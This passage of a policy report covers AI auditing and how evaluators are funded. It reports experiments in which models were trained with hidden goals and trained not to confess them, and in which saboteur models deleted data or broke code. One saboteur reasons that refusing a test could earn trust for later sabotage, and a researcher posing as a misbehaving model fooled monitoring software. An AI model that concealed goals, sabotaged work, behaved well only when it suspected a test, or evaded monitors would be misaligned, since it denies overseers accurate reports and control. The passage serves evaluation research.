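One model with one hidden goal is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave each model one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain settings, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behavior using either sample conversations that showed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behavior when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates of about 9% for models trained on conversations and 51% for those trained on documents. They therefore trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a stricter method that also penalized confessions.

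The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. Another model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. Researchers tried 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per target model for each set, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
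|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| Generating user messages in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| "Honesty" steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside the chat format, where its training against confession may have less effect. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In the three best setups, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

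Honesty steering changes the target model's internal activity to make the model more truthful. But steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent wasted time investigating.

How researchers trained the target affected the results as much as the tools did. Agents averaged 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter training, they averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these groups best resembles a frontier model that has learned an unwanted behavior in ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that audit results vary with how well a biased test model has kept its other abilities.

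Agents sometimes had the right evidence and misread it. Petri's summaries of one target plainly described its growing enthusiasm during conversations, but agents mistook this for sycophancy and missed the planted behavior. The summaries also drew agents' attention away from other problems. Agents with the summaries identified a bias toward animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them, though they identified excessive deference to users in 41, compared with 17.

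Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, because a real evaluator would have to investigate all ten. Every target also had a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow training leaves recognizable traces. However, a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better.

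### Evidence lost in the average

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless versions without that training. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to examine the results.

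The researcher identified all five models correctly and found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The automated report and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had scored individual transcripts of sabotage correctly almost every time, but the evidence was lost when the system summarized thousands of transcripts. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1.

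The comparison was unusually hard because even the harmless versions misbehaved more than the public Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic could have identified all three saboteurs from their scores alone if it had compared them with the public model. But the test was also easy in one way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### Correcting a judge's count

A judge model can miss bad behavior or flag a harmless transcript. Two numbers describe how often it gets each kind of transcript right:

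- **Sensitivity** is the share of transcripts with the behavior that the judge flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of transcripts without the behavior that the judge passes.

To estimate them, people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction first published in 1978:

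**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a judge flags 80% of the transcripts that contain a behavior (its sensitivity), correctly clears 97% of those that don't (its specificity), and flags 5% of transcripts overall. The corrected estimate of how often the behavior occurs is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. In 1,000 transcripts, about 26 contain the behavior, and the judge flags 21 of them. It also flags 3% of the other 974, which adds 29 false alarms, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

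For rare behavior, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the true specificity were 95%, the corrected rate would be zero, and at 99% it would be 5.1%. With a human-labeled sample of 200 harmless and 50 bad transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from zero to about 5.6%, no matter how many transcripts the judge scores. Labeling 2,000 harmless transcripts would narrow the interval to about 1.6–3.6%, but at 20 minutes per transcript, that would take one person nearly 17 weeks.

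People could read just the 50 flagged transcripts in much less time, about 17 hours. They would confirm about 21 as bad. Dividing 21 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.80 again gives an estimate of 26 bad transcripts, without needing to estimate specificity. Evaluators would still need a sample of bad transcripts, including ones the judge missed, to estimate sensitivity.

Sometimes it is better to use human labels without an automated judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected scores to be more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A judge's advantage is largest when the true rate is near 50%, so it is least likely to help measure rare misbehavior.

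A correction that works for one model may also fail for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. At least until evaluators have shown that the judge's error rates are stable, they therefore need human-labeled transcripts from each new model, which adds work with every release.

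### Models that recognize a test

A judge can score a transcript correctly and still mislead evaluators if the target behaved well because it suspected a test. For example, a supposed employee ordered one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs to release another AI model outside the company without authorization. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered that this might be a test and that refusing would earn it trust for later sabotage. It then looked up the employee's emergency code, found no such code, and refused. An evaluator who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behavior.

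Auditing agents give targets many clues that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Petri's agents, when writing as users, used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people and asked 5.8 times as many questions. Some scenarios contained messages dated 2024, even though the target's training data were more recent.

According to Anthropic, Petri 2.0's realism check and rewritten seeds together cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The median reduction was 37.2% with the realism check alone and 21.7% with the rewritten seeds alone. These are relative reductions, so a model that had mentioned a test in 40% of conversations would still mention it in about 21% with both in place.

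Anthropic developed the remedies by looking at what models wrote about being tested. It expects the remedies to also make models less likely to recognize a test without mentioning it, but has no concrete evidence of how much. Most target models misbehaved about as often with the remedies as without them. Either recognizing the test had made little difference to their behavior, or they still recognized it but stopped mentioning it.

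Better writing cannot remove every clue that a scenario is a test. To test whether a model abuses power, testers have to give it unusual power, and that alone may reveal the test, however realistic the details are.

### Errors that related models share

A second judge, like a second test suite, catches only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. There is little evidence on how often models with similar training make the same errors. Among the five judges in the October 2025 Petri test, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with each other most, but two judges may agree because both are right. GPT-5's leniency toward OpenAI's models suggests a bias toward models from the same developer, though Anthropic calls the evidence for such bias slight. AuditBench can't be used to answer this question either, because its Claude investigator examined Llama models. To measure shared errors,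 researchers would have to compare both judges' verdicts with human labels and count the transcripts that both got wrong.

The risk of shared errors is greatest when the target, auditing agent and judge all come from one developer. Suppose the developer's training data lead all its models to overrate the company's products. The target recommends those products, the auditing agent runs no tests about them, and the judge rates the recommendations as accurate. The audit finds nothing wrong, and repeating it would not help. A judge from another company would be more likely to catch the error, but developers train on much of the same public text, so their models probably share some errors.

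### What people miss

Human testers also make mistakes. One of the four teams in Anthropic's 2025 game failed to find the hidden goal. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, testers who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Even the researcher who caught all three sabotaging models missed some evidence, including a prompt that led one of them to state its plan to sabotage Anthropic.

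People also cannot run enough trials to find rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take one person 25 weeks. The judge in the earlier example would flag about 92 of them, which a person could read in 31 hours. Reading only those would lower the chance of seeing at least one real case from 95% to about 91%.

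### Which verdicts need people

Automation can safely be used to prioritize what people read, and it can be used to answer questions that a program can check. Other verdicts need human work, and how much depends on the claim.

| Verdict | Can automation reach it alone? | What people need to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model ran a forbidden command | Yes, if a program can check the log | Check the program once |
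| These transcripts deserve attention | Yes | Read them |
| This transcript shows deception | No, because many flags may be false | Confirm the flag |
| The model deceives users 2.6% of the time | No | Label transcripts from that model |
| One model deceives users less than another | No, unless the judge's error rates are known to be stable | Label transcripts from both models |
| The model has a hidden goal | No | Investigate the evidence and test other explanations |

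Neither agents nor people can prove that a model never misbehaves. If a judge that catches 80% of cases of a behavior flags none in 3,000 conversations, evaluators can be 95% confident that the behavior occurs in fewer than about one in 800 such conversations. This bound assumes that the target behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

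## Paying for tests from a common fund

Even with automation, people have to check the results, and someone has to pay them. If the company that built the model pays, its money funds more testing but also gives evaluators a reason to please the company. Supporters of a common fund want to pay for testing without creating that incentive. Companies or donors would pay into the fund, and its administrator would hire the evaluators.

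### The trouble with company-paid tests

Evaluators rely on philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Their contracts with the companies they examine can create a conflict of interest, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker behind two new laws on AI auditors, has pointed out (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). A voluntary accord that President Trump presented in September 2026 encourages developers to work with an outside auditor. Who should pay was still unsettled in October, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

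Evaluators can have ties to AI companies besides fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators come from AI companies and may still own shares they cannot yet sell. Others may later take jobs at companies they have tested. As a warning, they cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

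### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors no longer work for the company they audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that an audit often cost less than the pollution measurements it was supposed to include, so auditors had probably skipped some of them. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulate matter, but the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

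Under Gujarat's existing rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could lose their certificates for false reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating evaluators, but rotation was not enough in Gujarat.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants between the old system and a new one, which covered 233 plants according to 3ie, a funder of the study. The new system made four changes:

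- Each plant had to use an auditor drawn at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random sample of readings on unannounced visits. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than better auditors. Plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

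Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the effect of the central pool alone is unknown. The random checks would also be harder to copy for AI. A second evaluator could repeat a fifth of all tests, but this would increase the work by as much as 20% and require access to the same version of the model. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that did not submit an audit, whereas most AI developers can still turn evaluators away.

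### Koivula and Tlaie's fund

Koivula and Tlaie want leading AI companies to finance an AI Assessment Fund, with philanthropists adding to it. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and supply the first money. They suggest tying each company's payment to its spending on long-lived assets such as data centers:

**contribution = 0.05% × capital spending on general-purpose AI**

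A company spending $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say this is in the same range as the average S&P 500 company's audit fees. Contributions would also grow automatically as companies build more.

But the formula could miss important developers. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may record the rent as a running cost and owe very little, no matter how dangerous its models are. Cloud companies would have to decide how much of a data center serves AI development. Charging a percentage of all AI computing costs, whether for bought or rented machines, would treat developers more equally, though the administrator would need to see their accounts.

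The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run it with input from industry and civil society. This arrangement would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. To qualify, evaluators would need experience in adversarial testing and strong internal security. Koivula and Tlaie do not say how the nonprofit would choose among qualified evaluators. A random draw, as in Gujarat, prevents favoritism but needs several evaluators with the right skills. For specialized work such as virology, there may be only one or two.

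Companies can also influence a test by helping to set its scope. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to keep a list of approved methods, developed with input from companies, academics and nonprofits. Companies could use that input to keep methods they dislike off the list. The proposal leaves open who decides which risks to test in a particular model. If the developer decides, it can steer evaluators toward tests it expects the model to pass, even though it no longer pays them directly.

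The proposal also leaves open who receives the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A common fund would also have to withhold each report from the other contributors, who compete with the tested company.

Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which evaluators can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund has few ways to penalize a company. It could expel the company, but would then lose the company's contribution.

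### Other ways to pay

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to company-paid audits and says that hybrids are possible. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any particular option because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

| Who pays | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tested company | Funding grows with demand for tests | Evaluators may soften findings to keep the contract |
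| The industry, through a levy | Evaluators have no single customer to please | Companies may jointly influence the fund |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may exclude AI risks or cap what they pay |
| Government | The money comes from outside the industry | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Business customers | They want products that work reliably | They may care less about harm to other people |
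| Philanthropists | Evaluators do not need developers' money | A few donors can shape what gets tested |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate results, but only up to the limit of the policy. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses only $1 billion even when an accident causes $100 billion in damage, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the worst outcomes. Koivula and Tlaie expect insurance to play a larger part once liability laws make clear who must pay for harm from AI.

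Public money can support a large team. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. But Founders Pledge, which advises donors, warns that political support for Britain's AI safety work has weakened and that what took years to build could disappear quickly. In *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), the NTIA, a US federal agency that advises on technology policy, favored more government support for independent auditing, including money for education and help with access.

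A neutral body could also assign evaluators while companies continue to provide the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, match them with audits, and finance the system through an opt-in industry fee. Who assigns the auditors may matter as much as who pays them, because auditors have much less to gain from pleasing a company that can't choose or dismiss them.

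### Existing funds and donors

The nearest thing to a common fund is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum set up in October 2023 with just over $10 million. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the investor Jaan Tallinn and several foundations. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, one company at the low end of their range would contribute almost as much as that whole fund.

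The fund has made two rounds of grants. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes these as awards to independent researchers. The grants may produce better tests, but they don't provide a standing budget for testing each new model. The remaining money will go to narrow research projects on urgent bottlenecks.

The fund's governance has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran it at first, with advice from a committee that was to include outside experts, people experienced in grantmaking and experts from AI companies, according to a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, whose members are AI developers, has managed the fund directly since then. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's role as a precedent for independent administration.

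METR takes no money from developers. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It has a small contract with the European Commission's AI Office. A common fund could also buy the tokens that developers now give METR for free, so that METR would not depend on a benefit they can withdraw.

More philanthropic money became available in October 2026, when a charity called SFC offered $5 million to $20 million for inspections between AI developers (杨, 2026, *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*). Developers would help check each other's safety before release, under an independent supervisor, though the inspected company would still have to agree. Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more in a one-to-two match with other donors.

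Donors can create conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators belong to a close-knit group that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has long worried about AI. Curi also reports attacks on some evaluators over such ties. Bak-Coleman's examples include Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former METR executive who was also a founding advisor at Transluce. People also often move between developers and auditing groups. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked on policy at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

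The donor lists support part of this criticism. Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation have funded both METR and the AI Safety Fund, and Tallinn has backed the AI Safety Fund and the new inspections. Shared donors could lead evaluators to concentrate on the same risks, though they do not prove that anyone changed a finding. An administrator who wants an independent second opinion should check for such ties.

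### How much testing money can buy

A fund can increase the supply of testing only until it runs out of trained people:

**tester-weeks supplied = the smaller of (money ÷ cost per tester-week) and (trained testers × weeks each can work)**

Suppose a tester-week costs $10,000, including salary and overhead but not computing. A $50 million contribution would buy 5,000 tester-weeks, or a year's work from about 109 people who each work 46 weeks. Five contributions of that size would pay for more than 540 people for a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

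If all the trained testers already have work, extra money mostly raises their pay. For example, if funding grows by 50% and the number of testers by 10%, each tester-week costs 36% more (1.5 / 1.1 ≈ 1.36). Barnes, who heads METR, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. Higher pay could attract people from those companies, which would add to external testing but might weaken the companies' own safety teams. Hiring from another evaluator would not increase the total amount of external testing.

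Training is slower but does create new capacity. NTIA's *Ecosystem requirements* calls a supply of qualified auditors and testers the "linchpin" of good evaluation and recommends investing more in training students. A fund with guaranteed income could hire trainees and keep them for years, a commitment that is risky for an evaluator that relies on one-year grants. At METR, donations have grown much faster than staff.

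Money buys computing and test materials much faster, but it does not buy access to models. When OpenAI gave SecureBio four days to test Astra, a larger budget could have paid for more people but not for another day. Evaluators paid by a fund might still soften a finding because they hope to test the developer's next model.

The fund's administrator could make access a condition of membership, for instance by requiring the 20 business days of access that AEF-1 recommends. A developer can easily replace one evaluator that asks for more time, but would find it harder to turn down a fund that most evaluators worked for.

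### Companies that don't pay and companies that pay most

Suppose five companies each put $20 million into a fund and one leaves. That company saves $20 million, and the fund loses a fifth of its income. If the fund keeps testing the company's models, the other four pay for those tests. If it stops, fewer models are tested, and the company most reluctant to accept outside testing may be the one that avoids it. The company that left still benefits if the fund's work makes customers trust AI products in general.

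The opt-in fee in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal would not solve this problem. A compulsory levy would solve it for companies under a government's jurisdiction, but not for developers abroad. Governments could also refuse to buy AI systems from companies that don't pay into the fund, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of public contracts.

Large contributors create the opposite problem, because the fund would struggle without them. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, a fund with three companies that spend $100 billion each and two that spend $19 billion each would collect $169 million. The three largest would provide 89% of it, and the fund would lose 30% of its income if any one of them left. An administrator who depends on that money might avoid hiring an evaluator whom a major contributor dislikes.

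Collecting several years' contributions in advance would make contributors' threats to leave less effective. The fund could also deny contributors any vote on individual evaluators or tests. They would still have some influence by advising on methods. The administrator would need its own technical experts to judge that advice, and would have to hire them from the same small pool as the evaluators.

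## Companies and evaluators testing together

In a testing consortium, evaluators and often developers share funding and the work of finding specialists, negotiating access and solving technical problems. A common fund only pays for testing, so each evaluator still does this work alone.

### What a consortium can share

Specialists are the scarcest resource evaluators can share. Suppose four evaluators each need a virologist for ten weeks a year. If each hires one, the four virologists do only 40 weeks of virology between them, though each could work 46. One shared virologist could do all of it and have six weeks left. But this works only if the four jobs come at different times. When developers allow just a few days for testing, two releases in the same week require two virologists.

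Evaluators can also share secure facilities. They need isolated computers to run models that lack safeguards, and strict controls on confidential information. Software is easier to share than facilities. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, for use by others, including at least one government unit.

Access agreements take up lawyers' time more than testers' time, but a test cannot start without one. If six evaluators each sign a separate agreement with each of five developers, they have to negotiate 30. If all eleven organizations sign with a central body instead, they need only 11. The saving depends on everyone accepting similar terms, which is unlikely when some developers share far more than others.

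Members of a consortium can also share methods and findings while these are still useful. An evaluator that finds a way around one model's safeguards could tell the other members the same day, and they could try it on the models they are testing.

### The 2023 proposal

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a body to coordinate developers, evaluators and governments. They listed six outside organizations that evaluated frontier models for large-scale risks and thought only one, the RAND Corporation, had a strong record of objective research. They worried that developers would shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and that evaluators would focus on a few popular risks and neglect others, such as the concentration of power.

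Under their plan, testing would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer applies to the consortium before it trains an advanced model.
2. The consortium classifies the model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by its training compute. A fringe model is advanced enough to need rigorous tests but is no longer at the forefront.
3. The consortium assigns evaluators according to their strengths. They test frontier models throughout training and look for unexpected abilities.
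4. Each evaluator writes a report and recommends approving or rejecting the model.
5. If evaluators find a dangerous new ability, the consortium alerts other evaluators and developers, coordinates a response such as a pause, and updates its standards.

The plan saves expert time by reserving the best evaluators for frontier models. Fringe models would face equally strict tests, but evaluators would already have developed those tests when similar models were at the frontier. Commercial testing firms could run the tests, and perhaps software could do much of the work.

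The consortium would limit the number of evaluators it certifies for each risk, so that they compete on quality. It would also set prices, partly to attract evaluators to neglected risks, although this could conflict with US antitrust law. Limiting certificates seems poorly suited to a field that already has too few evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that demand could exceed the supply of certified evaluators and suggest calling on academics when it does.

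The proposal suggests two kinds of membership to deal with conflicts of interest. Active members would make decisions and write standards. Organizations with a real or perceived conflict could join only as passive members, without those powers. This would keep developers from controlling the tests of their own models, but it might also exclude most evaluators from active membership. The proposal describes the evaluators of frontier models other than RAND as having strong ties to the companies they test, so a strict rule in 2023 could have left RAND as the only active evaluator.

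Gruetzemacher and colleagues also considered concealing which evaluator had tested which model, so that evaluators could reject a model without risking future work. They doubted this was realistic, because evaluators and developers know each other too well.

They thought a consortium could fail by turning into a lobbying group or by writing standards that nobody enforces. Companies might also join only to steer the tests or to learn from others without contributing. If support was weak, the founders could start with standards alone, or with a small trial involving a few evaluators and at least one willing developer.

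### The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange

Four efforts in 2025 and 2026 resemble those smaller beginnings. Two tested models, and two set out how evaluators and developers should work together.

| Effort | Models and companies | Access | Control over publication | Work it can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange | Six released models from two companies | Public interface, with some filters relaxed | Each company published its own findings | Writing new tests |
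| METR's pilot | The most capable internal models at four companies | Internal models, written reasoning and confidential information | Companies could withhold confidential evidence but not edit the report | Designing an assessment for each company |
| AEF-1 | None of its own | Sets minimum conditions | Sets minimum conditions for disclosure | Negotiating basic terms each time |
| OpenAI's playbook | None of its own | Asks evaluators to disclose what they had | Lists what reports should disclose | Working out how someone else ran a test |

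In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies had already released the models, so the findings could influence later models but not the decision to release these.

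The companies saved labor by using tests they already had, with few changes. Anthropic's most labor-intensive test used an auditing agent with 250 seed prompts, and each score was an average over about 1,250 conversations. A second agent looked for worrying behavior without being given any scenarios. It investigated each model 50 times for about 30 minutes each, or about 25 hours of running time per model.

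Each company learned about its own models from the other's tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than it expected, while o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts. It also valued Anthropic's scenarios on subjects outside its own priorities, such as whistleblowing.

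But developers know their own models best, and that distorted some results. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic thought its software was almost certainly the cause. In one test, OpenAI sent Claude messages that people had used to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. Claude did well, but the messages exploited other models' weaknesses.

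OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought that more standardized software would make future exchanges easier. But Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because of the logistical work, and thought that publishing test materials would reach more evaluators. Their view seems right for routine tests, but an exchange is more useful for tests that a developer won't publish, or for scenarios that a rival would not think of.

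The exchange was also less independent than a test by a nonprofit. The companies compete for customers, so each has a reason to find fault with the other. Each also knew the other was about to publish findings on its models, which could encourage restraint. They showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped facilitate the exchange, but the companies chose the tests.

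### METR's pilot with four companies

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaping human control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how staff used those models. METR could also read the models' chains of thought. METR lists Amazon as another partner in its risk assessment pilots, but the Frontier Risk Report does not cover Amazon.

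METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also studied incidents the companies reported to it privately. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

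An evaluator with only public access could not have obtained some of this evidence. The companies told METR how their models were built, and METR learned from this that none of the most capable ones could reason through a long series of steps without writing them out. Software that reads the written reasoning therefore has a good chance of detecting a plan to do harm.

METR also lent specialists to individual companies. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. Later in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, both small organizations, each provided one employee for a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system. According to METR, the two testers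 found a number of new weaknesses.

Every participating company received a private report. According to METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which of their confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report. secureainow, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, emphasizes that the companies had no right to approve the final report and wants Congress to require such assessments. Readers can still be unable to check a conclusion when evidence is withheld, as in METR's later study of Anthropic.

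METR's main conclusions cover all four companies together. This may have made it easier for the companies to share embarrassing incidents, but it also makes the conclusions less useful to customers and lawmakers who want to compare companies. For example, METR found that monitoring systems varied in quality, but readers cannot learn from a joint conclusion whose system needs the most work.

METR thinks regular assessments of a whole company are more promising for this kind of risk than a new assessment for every public release. Company-wide assessments could also save labor. Suppose a company releases eight versions a year and assessing each one takes four tester-weeks, or 32 in total. Two company-wide assessments of ten tester-weeks each would take 20 and would also cover models the company never releases. They would not replace tests of a particular version's knowledge of biology or hacking.

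Arranging the pilot also took work. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised on how to structure the pilot and negotiate its agreements. METR may be able to reuse much of that work if the same companies take part again, but all four took part voluntarily and any of them could decline the next round.

### Common terms for access and reporting

Evaluators can also cooperate on the conditions they ask for. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, produced AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and disclosure.

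A shared minimum standard could make it harder for developers to replace an evaluator who asks for more time, as could a fund that most evaluators work for. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and SecureBio had far less time with Astra than the standard recommends. An evaluator in that position has to choose between a rushed test and no test. If it accepts the rushed test, it can at least state which conditions the developer did not meet.

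OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more about how to design and report a test. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and asked them questions as a user would. Agents also use tools and work through long tasks, so their results depend much more on how the evaluator sets up the test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an evaluator's report increasingly needs to disclose:

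- the system tested
- the tools and harness available to it
- the methods used to bring out its abilities
- the resources available for the test
- the checks on the results.

These details can save a second evaluator from repeating a test just to learn how the first one ran it. In the 2025 exchange, for example, readers who knew that Anthropic had used software built for Claude could give less weight to the tool-use errors by OpenAI's models. The playbook comes from a company that outsiders test, and a developer could publish excellent reporting rules but still give evaluators too little time to follow them. Evaluators therefore have reason to compare the playbook with AEF-1 before adopting it.

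### When a shared tester makes a mistake

If several developers use the same tester, one mistake can affect them all. Meta and Google both linked test incidents in 2026 to Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks. One faulty setup might have affected both companies, or Irregular might have made separate mistakes.

OpenAI (2026) also reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended limits. It attributed the incidents to how the tests were set up and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities. A hacking test on a model with weakened safeguards can be especially damaging if the tester doesn't isolate the model.

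Sharing a contractor makes it less likely that any developer has a problem, but more likely that all of them do at once. Suppose every contractor has a 10% chance each year of a serious fault that affects all its clients. If five developers use five separate contractors, there is a 41% chance that at least one developer has a problem, but almost no chance that all five do. If they share one contractor, there is a 10% chance that all five have a problem at once. In both cases, an average of 0.5 developers a year are affected.

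Sharing a contractor therefore does not increase the average number of affected developers, but it makes a bad year much worse. If all five developers suspend the contractor while it investigates, they may lose their external tests at the same time. But five clients together can afford better safeguards than any one could alone. If those safeguards halved the chance of a fault, they would halve the average number of affected developers.

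A shared evaluator is also a more attractive target for thieves because it holds several companies' secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

Evaluators can limit the damage by keeping each client's models, passwords and data separate. For the riskiest tests, a second organization could check beforehand that the model is properly isolated. Contractors could also promise to warn clients promptly of any fault that might affect them, even one found in another company's test. In the 2023 proposal, the consortium would circulate warnings about dangerous abilities, and it could do the same for testing accidents. Developers would still need a second evaluator in each important risk area,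 which would use up some of the labor that sharing saves.

### Lead auditors and subcontractors

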